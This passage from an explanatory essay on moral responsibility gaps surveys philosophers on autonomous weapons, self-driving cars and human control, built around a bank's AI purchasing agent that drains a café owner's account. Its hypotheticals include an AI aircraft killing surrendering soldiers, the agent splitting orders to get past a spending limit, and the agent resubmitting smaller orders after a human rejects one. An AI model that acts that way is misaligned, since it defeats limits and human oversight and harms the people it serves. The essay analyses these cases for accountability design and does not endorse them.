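Matthias therefore thinks society must either give up machines that learn or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover everything they do. He doubts that most people would give up planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and he calls for changes in moral practice and in the law. Human supervision often does not solve the problem, he says, because the supervisor may lack the knowledge to check the machine, or the machine may react faster than any person could. The cancer program, for example, was meant for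 places without an experienced pathologist, so nobody there could check it.

Matthias also admits that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician steers a rover from Earth with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole hidden by a sandstorm, nobody blames her and the public pays for the loss. One could reasonably ask why losing the learning rover isn't just another such accident.

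### Sparrow's killer robots

The central case in war is much harder to dismiss as an accident. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has reasons, though not good ones, and it hasn't mistaken the soldiers for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it aims to frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

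Sparrow holds that an army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards this as the minimum respect that enemies owe each other. Families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why, and if no one were responsible, there would be nobody to prosecute. He considers three candidates for this responsibility.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took over that risk. A system that learns can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

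Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who fires a long-range shell accepts that it may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails when the weapon chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions but don't determine them. The more the weapon decides, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

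That leaves the machine itself. For Sparrow, to be responsible is to be a proper target of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. Docking a machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine suffered, and in a way that would make people feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a full moral person, and armies would have no reason to prefer it to human soldiers, since they wanted robots in order to avoid risking the lives of people who matter. Sparrow's view thus excludes a moral agent that nobody can wrong, which List and Semler think possible.

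He concludes that it is wrong to send such weapons to war, because either nobody is responsible for the deaths or an officer is punished for something outside her control. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a while, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can attack the radio link. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a United Nations report on Libya, according to which a Kargu-2 drone may already have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator.

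Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how responsibility could disappear like this. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle don't fully control them, but children don't understand enough to be responsible for killing. Sparrow expects machines to remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future, making their own decisions without being able to be responsible for them.

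*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same example against him. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, although he could not control what the child did. The chapter also describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. It argues that the driver is responsible, although he had no control during the seizure, because he knew the danger, was able to weigh it against his wish to drive, and chose to drive. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon knowing that it may kill the wrong people is in the same position.

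Sparrow also assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer is an adult who could have refused. So the machine's autonomy can't be enough to excuse the officer. She might be excused because she neither wanted nor expected the massacre. The driver is to blame for taking a risk, not for attacking a cyclist, and the officer likewise seems guilty of something less than a war crime. Part of Sparrow's problem therefore remains, because although someone may be responsible, it may not be for anything as grave as what happened.

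The chapter accepts that there could be a complete gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so much depends on how we describe them. Nobody could have foreseen that Ines's program would split its orders to reach a weekend discount, but anyone at the bank could have foreseen that a program with access to an account might spend too much. If the broad description is the right one, the bank took a known risk and there is no gap. If only the narrow one counts, almost any new failure leaves a gap, including failures that a careful bank would have guarded against. A fair standard has to lie between them, at the level of detail where someone could have acted usefully on the knowledge. A daily spending limit would have stopped the 19 orders, and the bank could have set one without knowing about the supplier's discount.

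### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. In their example, a car crashes while its driver is relying on an automated system. The system comes from a carmaker and uses software from a second company and machine learning from a third, trained on data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. Any of these people or organizations may have acted wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. If such excuses become routine, people have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

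A gap in moral accountability can arise even if nothing goes wrong. A doctor who uses an AI system to reach a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient why she reached it, and the system's designers may not know either. She then can't have the conversation about reasons that he wants, even if he isn't looking for someone to blame.

Public accountability is the duty of politicians and officials to explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take an example from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described how some US states used digital systems from private companies to allocate welfare benefits. The contractors were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes. Case workers used to meet applicants, answer their questions and exercise some discretion. With the new systems, much of that discretion passes to programmers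 and data analysts whom applicants never meet.

The gap in active responsibility comes before any harm. People may not recognise their duty, as when a manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her product makes life more convenient and that its effects on people's privacy are not her concern. Or they may recognise their duty but be unable to fulfil it, as when a soldier knows the laws of war but lacks the training to use a new AI weapon within them.

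Much of this has little to do with machine learning. The contractors' silence may come from commercial secrecy, and the manager's attitude from the business culture. So someone can clearly be to blame while another gap remains. The manager at Ines's bank is to blame for removing the limit, but if the developer treats its records as a trade secret, the bank's head of customer service still can't explain the orders to Ines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no single technical or legal fix will close all the gaps, because they have different sources. They propose designing for meaningful human control instead.

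### Königs asks what is bad about a gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. He issues two challenges, to show when such gaps occur and to explain why anyone should worry about them.

To examine when a responsibility gap can arise, Königs describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle by herself and sends it out, unable to control or predict it. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Nobody would say that its autonomy excuses her. The same goes for someone who is reckless or who wants the vehicle to hurt people. So gaps can arise only if everyone involved took due care. Königs then asks what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one, and says that nobody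 has given a clear answer.

The 19 orders suggest one. If an ordinary program placed those orders, its maker could have found the fault by reading the code, and would be to blame for missing it. The maker of an AI model can test it thoroughly and still miss the fault, so failing to foresee what the system will do is more excusable. Königs could reply that a company that can't read its own product has to be more cautious in other ways, such as setting tighter limits. That is a good reply, and it means that gaps will be rarer than Matthias expected, but some will remain.

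Königs takes the worry about responsibility gaps to be that people will stop being careful if they can't be blamed, punished or made to pay. But if gaps arise only when people are careful, careless people can still face all three. He adds that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even if she isn't to blame for it.

The usual rules for conduct in war require an army to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means. An army could follow all these rules with nobody responsible for the deaths, and having a responsible general would not ensure that it followed them. Sparrow therefore needs an additional rule that someone must be responsible, which he bases on respect for the enemy. Königs also replies to this argument, saying that people can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence,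 and that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect.

The reply about saving lives is strong, and it would be decisive if autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians. The reply about monuments is not strong, because Sparrow says the families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why, and they can't learn that from a monument.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection, saying that if the word "gap" implies that something is wrong, his claim becomes that there are no gaps. Champagne's objection therefore changes how Königs should word his conclusion but does not show that it is false.

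A more serious difficulty is that penalties for carelessness work only if someone can detect the carelessness. A company that skipped its tests and one that ran them may release models that fail in the same way, and an outsider who sees only the failure can't tell which company was careless. Incentives therefore depend on what others can prove, which Königs doesn't address because he discusses what people deserve. He also considers only blame, payment and punishment, so his argument doesn't cover the patient who wants his diagnosis explained.

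### Tigard denies that there is one

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with those who want to restrict AI because of the gap and with those who hope to bridge it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If people can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for such a target is mistaken and there is still no gap. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines.

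Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that when a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real issue is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

This works well for the lift. An executive who insisted that someone must be to blame for his half-hour wait would be mistaken, and he would do better to ask for a backup. It is less convincing for the surrendering soldiers. Their families don't seem confused when they ask who will answer for the killings, though they might be if they asked the same about deaths in an earthquake. They ask because someone decided to send the weapon. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp recommend asking whether that decision was wrong, and if it was, someone is to blame.

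If the decision was reasonable, Tigard is probably right that nobody is an appropriate target for blame. People may still want to see someone punished, a mismatch philosophers call a retribution gap. Ines could also agree that nobody deserves blame for the 19 orders and still want her money back, an explanation, and some assurance that it won't happen again. Neither of Tigard's two possibilities determines whether she should get these.

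### Danaher welcomes some gaps

Danaher agrees that there are gaps but thinks it would sometimes be a mistake to fill them. He begins with tragic choices, in which two moral duties conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whoever chooses does some wrong. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may feel guilty whichever she saves. She can try to estimate how many years of healthy life each choice would save, but the patient who died still had a claim to her help.

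Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can convince themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, which rewards ignorance. They can take responsibility for it, which builds character but also brings distress and unfair blame. Or they can delegate it, which often just moves the distress to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher claims that delegating to a machine would cause less distress, because present-day machines suffer none. But people get this benefit only if they don't then trace the responsibility back to themselves.

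He limits the claim to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust with the trade-offs. He also warns that people who delegate too many moral decisions may lose the ability to make them.

Danaher discusses an objection from Ezio Di Nucci. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for deciding how much money each treatment gets, they should still be responsible when they leave that decision to a machine. Danaher replies that delegating is a separate decision, which can be blameless even if the choice itself couldn't be. When two farmers take a land dispute to an arbitrator, the point is for the ruling to be the arbitrator's and not theirs. He also thinks nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, whoever makes it.

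That last reply is the better one, but it weakens the case for the machine. If the doctor did nothing blameworthy in choosing between her patients, people can stop blaming her without handing the choice to software. The machine would still spare her the distress, but it might also leave the family of the dead patient with no explanation. A hospital could partly meet the family's need for one by naming someone who must explain how the system works and why the hospital uses it, but who wouldn't be blamed for each death.

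Critics also worry that companies will use machines to hide their own part in a harm, which Danaher's sources call agency laundering. One of their examples is Facebook, which denied responsibility after its algorithm helped advertisers place antisemitic ads. Neither that case nor Ines's coffee was tragic. Few commercial harms will meet Danaher's condition, so a bank can't use his argument to excuse emptying a customer's account.

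### The problem of many hands

Situations in which nobody seems responsible also arise without AI. *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press) describes cases in which it is reasonable to hold a group jointly responsible, but difficult or impossible to assign each member a share of the responsibility. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the designers had not fitted indicator lights to warn the captain.

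Blame is hard to divide in such cases partly because lapses that each look minor can together cause a disaster. Suppose a ship needs three checks, the person in charge of each forgets it on one trip in 50, and the ship sinks only if all three forget on the same trip. If their lapses are independent, one person's lapse leads to a sinking only $\tfrac{1}{50} \times \tfrac{1}{50}$ of the time, or once in 2,500 times. In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) imagines a similar shipwreck, with sloppy maintenance and an approved but riskier route, in which the responsibility of everyone involved doesn't add up to the harm.

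Llorca Albareda (2025, *Uncovering the gap*) argues that the gap in AI reduces to this older problem or to the question of collective agency. If only individuals can be responsible, we need to know how to divide responsibility among many of them, but if groups can be responsible too, we need to know when to treat a group as an agent. The café case often fits this well. Dozens of people at the developer and the bank may each have made a small, excusable mistake, and Ines could then hold the bank itself responsible, as Pettit's account of group agents allows.

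But Königs has his engineer build and launch her vehicle alone, to exclude the problem of many hands. She was careless, but suppose she had done everything anyone could reasonably ask, and the vehicle had still injured a bystander in a way that nobody had foreseen. Only one person is involved, so any remaining gap comes from the machine's unpredictability. Llorca Albareda's reduction therefore seems right about most AI products, which companies build and sell, but not about every possible case.

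### Testing for a real gap

An investigator who can't find anyone responsible should first ask what is missing, and then whether it doesn't exist or is only hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with chewing gum on a pavement. Whoever dropped it is to blame, but the person who steps in it will never find out who did. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the single concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

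| What is missing | It doesn't exist if | It is only hard to find if |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Everyone took due care and nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Someone ignored a warning, but the records are private |
| An explanation | Even with full access, nobody can work out what the system responded to | The people who know won't say, or nobody has run the tests |
| Payment | Nobody has a duty to pay, and no fund covers the loss | Several parties could owe the money, and each points to another |
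| Prevention | Nobody can correct, limit or withdraw the system | Each party assumes that it is somebody else's job |

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm or can explain it, and people can't change that by deciding that a careful engineer was careless or that a model is understood. A society can still arrange compensation by creating a duty to pay or setting up a fund, as it already does with insurance. A company can also prevent further harm by correcting or withdrawing a faulty program, even if nobody is guilty or punished.

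The original café case has no responsibility gap, although Ines may need the bank's records to find the manager who removed the limit. In the case of the 19 orders, nobody may deserve blame if a limit on each order was reasonable care at the time. Engineers can look for an explanation by running the program again without the weekend discount and seeing whether it still splits its orders. The bank can refund the 9,400 euros and add a daily limit. Once the cause is public, another bank that still limits only single orders is careless, and its customers have someone to blame.

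## Finding the people who had control

If someone at the bank or the developer is to blame for Ines's original loss, it is because of something they did or failed to do before that Saturday night. Philosophers have proposed several ways to find that person, and a few ways to make someone answerable when nobody else is. Any of these methods, used carelessly, can lead us to hold someone responsible who had very little control.

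### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The driver with epilepsy seemed to be to blame for his crash because he had chosen to drive. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it follows blame back to an earlier choice the person controlled. Their usual example is a drunk driver, who may be too impaired to control his car by the time he hits a cyclist. Tracing can also put the blame on someone else, such as a colleague who secretly drugged the driver's tea.

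Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use this idea to find the people behind a machine. They distinguish its operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has no operators, so nobody is directly to blame for the harm it does, but a negligent engineer may be indirectly to blame. Anyone who uses a machine in the hope of escaping blame may also be indirectly to blame, because they chose to set up the loophole. The manager who switched off Ines's spending limit is an enabler, and the trace leads directly to him.

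Sometimes tracing responsibility leads to several people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a pilot whose plane has a system that steers it away from other aircraft. She ought to check beforehand that the system will let her do what she should do in an emergency, or have someone check for her. If she doesn't, and the system later prevents her from avoiding a collision, she may be to blame. But she also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if she did her part, responsibility may lie with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make it reasonably easy for users to check. The bank made that harder for Ines by not passing on the developer's warning.

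The strongest objection to tracing is that there is always an earlier choice. The program would not have bought the coffee if investors had not funded the software company, or if researchers had not invented neural networks. Gong (2025) proposes assigning responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did something that left the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from it. This rules out most remote causes, since a researcher who published a training method decades ago did not expect to benefit from a bank's purchasing agent. But it seems to include Ines, who gave the program access to her account to save money on coffee. It would also miss a careless hospital volunteer who set up an unsafe system without expecting to gain anything.

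What people could have known at the time is a better limit, though a demanding one. The philosopher Manuel Vargas showed why in 2005 with a character called Jeff, who decided at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seemed popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off cruelly without noticing it. His cruelty traces back to his decision, but he could not have foreseen the layoffs when he made it. The drunk driver, by contrast, risked the kind of crash he caused. A developer who knows only that a model might go wrong somehow is closer to Jeff, while one whose tests showed the model overbuying is closer to the driver.

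Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, go further and deny that knowing about a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the harm. A tourist knows that a thief might mug him, but if he takes sensible precautions and is mugged anyway, he isn't responsible. They are right about the tourist, but he risks mainly his own safety, and the thief is to blame. A bank that releases an AI purchasing agent puts its customers' money at risk for its own profit, and there may be nobody else to blame if the money is lost. So the bank has to justify the risk to the people who bear it, and it is to blame if it can't. If it can, and it took due care, tracing won't identify anyone to blame.

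### Harm as something people did unintentionally

Another way to connect people to the harm is to treat it as something they did. In Donald Davidson's example, a man comes home and flips a switch, which lights up the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson held that the man did one thing that can be described in several ways. He intentionally turned on the light and unintentionally alerted the burglar.

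By the same reasoning, when a bank switches on a purchasing agent that empties an account, the bank has unintentionally emptied the account. The harm is a human action even if nobody planned or foresaw it, and the program is only part of how the people did it. The bank therefore cannot treat the loss as something that merely happened near it, and it has a reason to apologise and explain, as anyone would after knocking over a stranger's drink.

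But people do many things unintentionally without being at fault. The man did nothing wrong by turning on his light, so someone still has to show that the bank was careless. The argument also weakens if another agent comes between the person and the result. If the burglar panics and shoots a neighbour, nobody would say that the man with the light switch shot the neighbour. The café program's orders are closer to the light than to the burglar's shot, because the program pursued a goal but showed no sign of weighing moral reasons. As programs get better at responding to moral reasons, it will be harder to describe everything they do as something their owners did unintentionally.

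### Command and supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but denies that they act alone. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But Nyholm thinks that if her parents ask her to rake leaves and make sure she does it properly, they are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, because people choose its destination and its rules, and they can stop it or change it.

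Nyholm illustrates who is responsible when people and machines act together by imagining an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult is ready to step in with orders. Most people would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks the humans in charge of a robot have a role similar to the adult's, so the difficulty is deciding which of them is most responsible.

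Two accidents in 2016 show how much the answer can vary. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California. Google admitted it bore "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. In May, a man died when his Tesla, driving on autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible", but it too promised an update.

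Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer makes sense if the driver really is supervising the car, and Google's if the company monitors the car and adjusts its behaviour. Both conditions can hold at once. Tesla could improve the sensors and the driver could not, so the company had a kind of control that its statement did not mention.

Nyholm suggests asking five questions, which can also be put to the café program:

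- **Who was supervising it?** Nobody, on that night.
- **Who could start, take over or stop it?** The bank, and Ines if she had been awake and looking at her account.
- **Whose preferences did it follow?** Ines wanted cheap coffee, and the bank wanted fewer complaints about limits.
- **Who was best placed to observe it?** The bank, which could see the orders of all its customers.
- **Who understood, at least roughly, how it worked?** The developer, and the manager who had read its warning.

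He adds that ownership and official roles matter. Most of these answers point to the bank, although Ines is the only person who gave the program an instruction that day.

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that military commanders, too, can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, simply because they are in command. He rejected the assumption that a commander has no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. She can decide not to send it, even if she can't predict everything it will do.

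Both arguments are weakest when someone foresees a risk but not the act. The adult in Nyholm's example wanted the robbery. If she had sent the child to buy milk and the child had robbed the shop instead, she might be to blame for neglect or for leaving a gun within reach, but she would not be a robber. Ines's program and the aircraft in Sparrow's example are like the child sent for milk. Being in command shows that someone had to take precautions, but not that they committed the crime. Nyholm also accepts that a real gap in responsibility could open if people lost control of a system so completely that they could neither stop nor change it.

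### Meaningful human control

A person can be present without having control. During debates about autonomous weapons in the 2010s, campaigners and governments began to demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what made control meaningful. One worry was that an operator might only press a button whenever a light came on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply a detailed account by extending Fischer and Ravizza's test of guidance control to machines. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they set two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

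The first condition is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serve for the match and switches off the television, convinced that he has won this year's Wimbledon. But rain had stopped the match, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win this year's final, so the fan's belief is true. But the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so the belief doesn't track the result.

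A machine can be right in the same accidental way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the café case, a program might leave the rent money alone in ten ordinary months without tracking Ines's interest in paying her landlord. To find out whether it was tracking that interest, an investigator has to ask what it would have done if a discount had been on offer.

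The second condition is **tracing**, in a stricter sense than the one used for the drunk driver. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

After Ines's loss, the bank could redesign its purchasing agent to hold back enough for the rent, ask before buying more than a month's supply, and stop at a daily limit. It could also have a named manager who has seen the test results, knows which kinds of purchase still cause trouble, can switch the program off, and knows that customers will hold her to account. The agent's orders would then change when the relevant facts change, and one person would have both the technical and the moral understanding. This system would pass, even though no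 human approves individual orders.

The system that placed the 19 small orders may well have failed the tracing condition. Suppose the developer's engineers knew they had tested only large single purchases, but assumed the bank would set suitable limits. The bank's staff knew that setting limits was their job, but thought the tests had covered every kind of overbuying. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure in an army whose programmers expect commanders to use a weapon wisely, while the commanders overestimate the weapon. In both cases, each group understands only half the problem, so nobody satisfies the condition.

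They also suggest that engineers can help a system pass by making it more responsive or by simplifying its surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The people in charge also need to be able to judge the system, and a rule that makes them responsible doesn't give them that ability. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk that an enemy might take it over, and the training of its operators.

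The hardest question for this account is whose reasons the system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what she wants. They reply that control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient. That is a fair reply, but it means that victims could learn little about their safety from a certificate of human control.

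The original café case shows that responsibility doesn't always require meaningful control either. Nobody wanted the program to spend Ines's rent on coffee, so it failed the tracking condition, yet the manager is plainly to blame. The two conditions work better as requirements for designers than as a test of who is to blame afterwards.

### Taking responsibility without fault

If a small child breaks a neighbour's window, a parent who was watching carefully may still apologise and pay for the glass. She isn't to blame, but she takes responsibility for the damage. Some philosophers think people could close responsibility gaps in the same way.

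Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person in high office could agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare this to signing a blank cheque and call it scapegoating, because it holds someone responsible for wrongs she didn't commit. They add that it can't work for self-driving cars, whose owners usually hold no such office. Maximilian Kiener made a more modest proposal in 2022. He argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, without becoming guilty of it, by an act of will much like giving consent, either before or after the harm happens.

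Kiener's version avoids the objection that people can't become blameworthy just by announcing that they are. If they could, a murderer's friend could relieve him of his guilt by volunteering to take it. But people can create obligations by announcing them, as they do when they make a promise. If the bank's chief executive makes herself answerable for the 19 orders, she owes Ines an explanation that she might not have owed before.

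An executive who announces "I take full responsibility" makes only a gesture if she then explains nothing, pays nothing and changes nothing. So the people she addressed should be able to say what she now owes them and to complain if she doesn't provide it. It also matters whether she was free to refuse. A junior engineer whose employer pressed him to accept responsibility hasn't used a moral power of his own, and his acceptance may protect the person who pressed him. Voluntarily taking responsibility works best when the volunteer has the authority to open the records and change the system.

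Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that people should be allowed to use a machine only if they take responsibility for what it does. In their view, society grants freedom of action only to those who can respect other people's freedom and take the blame when they fail to. Machines can't, so a machine may act only under its user's right to act. The two expect this rule to push companies indirectly towards safer products, since customers would avoid machines that got them into trouble.

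This gives victims a clear person to turn to. If Ines's program had ordered a small roaster's entire stock and then cancelled, the roaster could complain to Ines. But she couldn't have read the developer's tests or rewritten the model, so it isn't reasonable to blame her as though she had cancelled the order herself. It may still be reasonable to ask her to settle with the roaster, especially if she can then recover the cost from the bank. Also, customers can discipline the companies only if they can tell which products are dangerous.

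### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would ask what control was missing rather than look for a missing culprit. They argue that the usual idea of a responsibility gap, in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed, contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So either somebody can be blamed or blame isn't fitting.

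Himmelreich's definition of a gap seems to avoid this argument. He holds that a gap exists when nobody is responsible for something a simple agent does, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. This definition is consistent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to the comparison because a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and nobody worries when young children aren't blamed. This is a good reason not to demand the same amount of blame whenever a machine replaces a person. But it doesn't remove the worry about the adults who give the machine the job, since they would not be allowed to give it to a child.

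Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the **control gap** instead. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and simple machines can at best imitate it. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver who causes an accident because the sun blinds her does not, however terrible the accident. They think the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, who have some weaknesses they can't help.

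From this they derive a duty of moral control, which falls on the enablers of a machine that isn't a moral agent. They must make sure it is fit to act before it acts. The duty is useful because they can break it without any accident happening. At Ines's bank, the gap opened as soon as the manager switched off the limit, and he was already at fault while every account was still full. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close such a gap, which would look like this at the bank:

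| Way to close the gap | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Make the agent a moral agent | Use a program that really recognises and acts on moral reasons, if anyone can build one |
| Give people meaningful control | Let trained staff see unusual patterns of orders and stop them |
| Engineer for safety | Build in a daily limit, and a delay that allows a customer to cancel |
| Restrict the circumstances | Let the program buy only from suppliers that accept returns |

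The last two need no progress in machine ethics. They reduce the control that the program needs by reducing the harm it can do.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke had already objected to an earlier version of this view. They argue that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she wrongs someone, so a wrong isn't an accident just because a machine's average risk is low. The comparison is imperfect, because the employee is a moral agent who can answer for each act and the machine isn't. But a wrong can still go unnoticed in an average. Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers and the program empties ten accounts a year, a rate of one in 10,000. If all ten belong to the bank's 1,000 seasonal businesses, their rate is one in 100. Someone at the bank should have noticed that, and telling the ice-cream seller who lost her savings that the overall risk was acceptable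 isn't an adequate answer. A control standard therefore needs a limit for each group that bears the risk, and someone still has to explain individual losses.

### The moral crumple zone

All these methods depend on correctly identifying who had control, and the most common mistake is to pick the person nearest to the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a human operator who protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a complex system's failure, despite having had limited control over it.

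Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the core. Operators had to judge it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

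Two weeks later a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, meaning the operators' mistakes. The operators had made the accident worse. But the managers had also made an error by keeping the reactor running when they had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble, and so had whoever designed a control room that misled the people in it.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel what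 the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus, the manufacturer, had begun to replace that type of sensor, but this plane still had the old ones.

This is a less clear example than Three Mile Island. Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to recover, and recovering from a stall is a basic skill. She thinks the system had left them poorly prepared to do so, because pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot lose practice. Yet certification rules treated the autopilot as working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, in which case only the pilots could have failed. The fair conclusion is that the pilots made serious mistakes and that other people made those mistakes much more likely.

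Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. It indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already identified the manufacturer's fault, whereas crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She wrote after one of Uber's self-driving test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and she expected such cars to create more crumple zones.

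A few signs suggest that someone is being used as a crumple zone:

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Too little time | How long the person had to react, compared with how long a proper check takes |
| Missing or misleading information | What the screen showed at the time, rather than what investigators learned later |
| No authority | Whether the person could stop the system without permission or fear of punishment |
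| A sudden handover | Whether the system did nearly everything until the moment it failed |
| A fault that others knew about | Who had the power to fix it, and why they hadn't |
| A system that officially worked | Whether the test covered people and machine together or only the machine |

None of these signs proves that the person is innocent. An operator who ignored a clear alarm when she had ten minutes and a stop button deserves blame, even if the designers deserve some too.

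A company can also create a crumple zone by trying to add human control. Suppose Ines's bank responds to the 19 orders by hiring a night clerk, Tomás, who must approve every order above 300 euros. The program sends him 400 an hour. A proper check takes two minutes, so he can do 30 an hour, and he approves the other 370 unchecked. His screen shows the supplier and the price but not the customer's balance. He can reject an order, but he can't pause the program, and the program often submits a slightly smaller order after a rejection.

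One night another café loses its savings, and the bank's records show that Tomás approved every order. He could be to blame if he was asleep at his desk. Otherwise an investigator should find out who decided that one clerk could handle 400 orders an hour, and whether Tomás ever told that person he couldn't.

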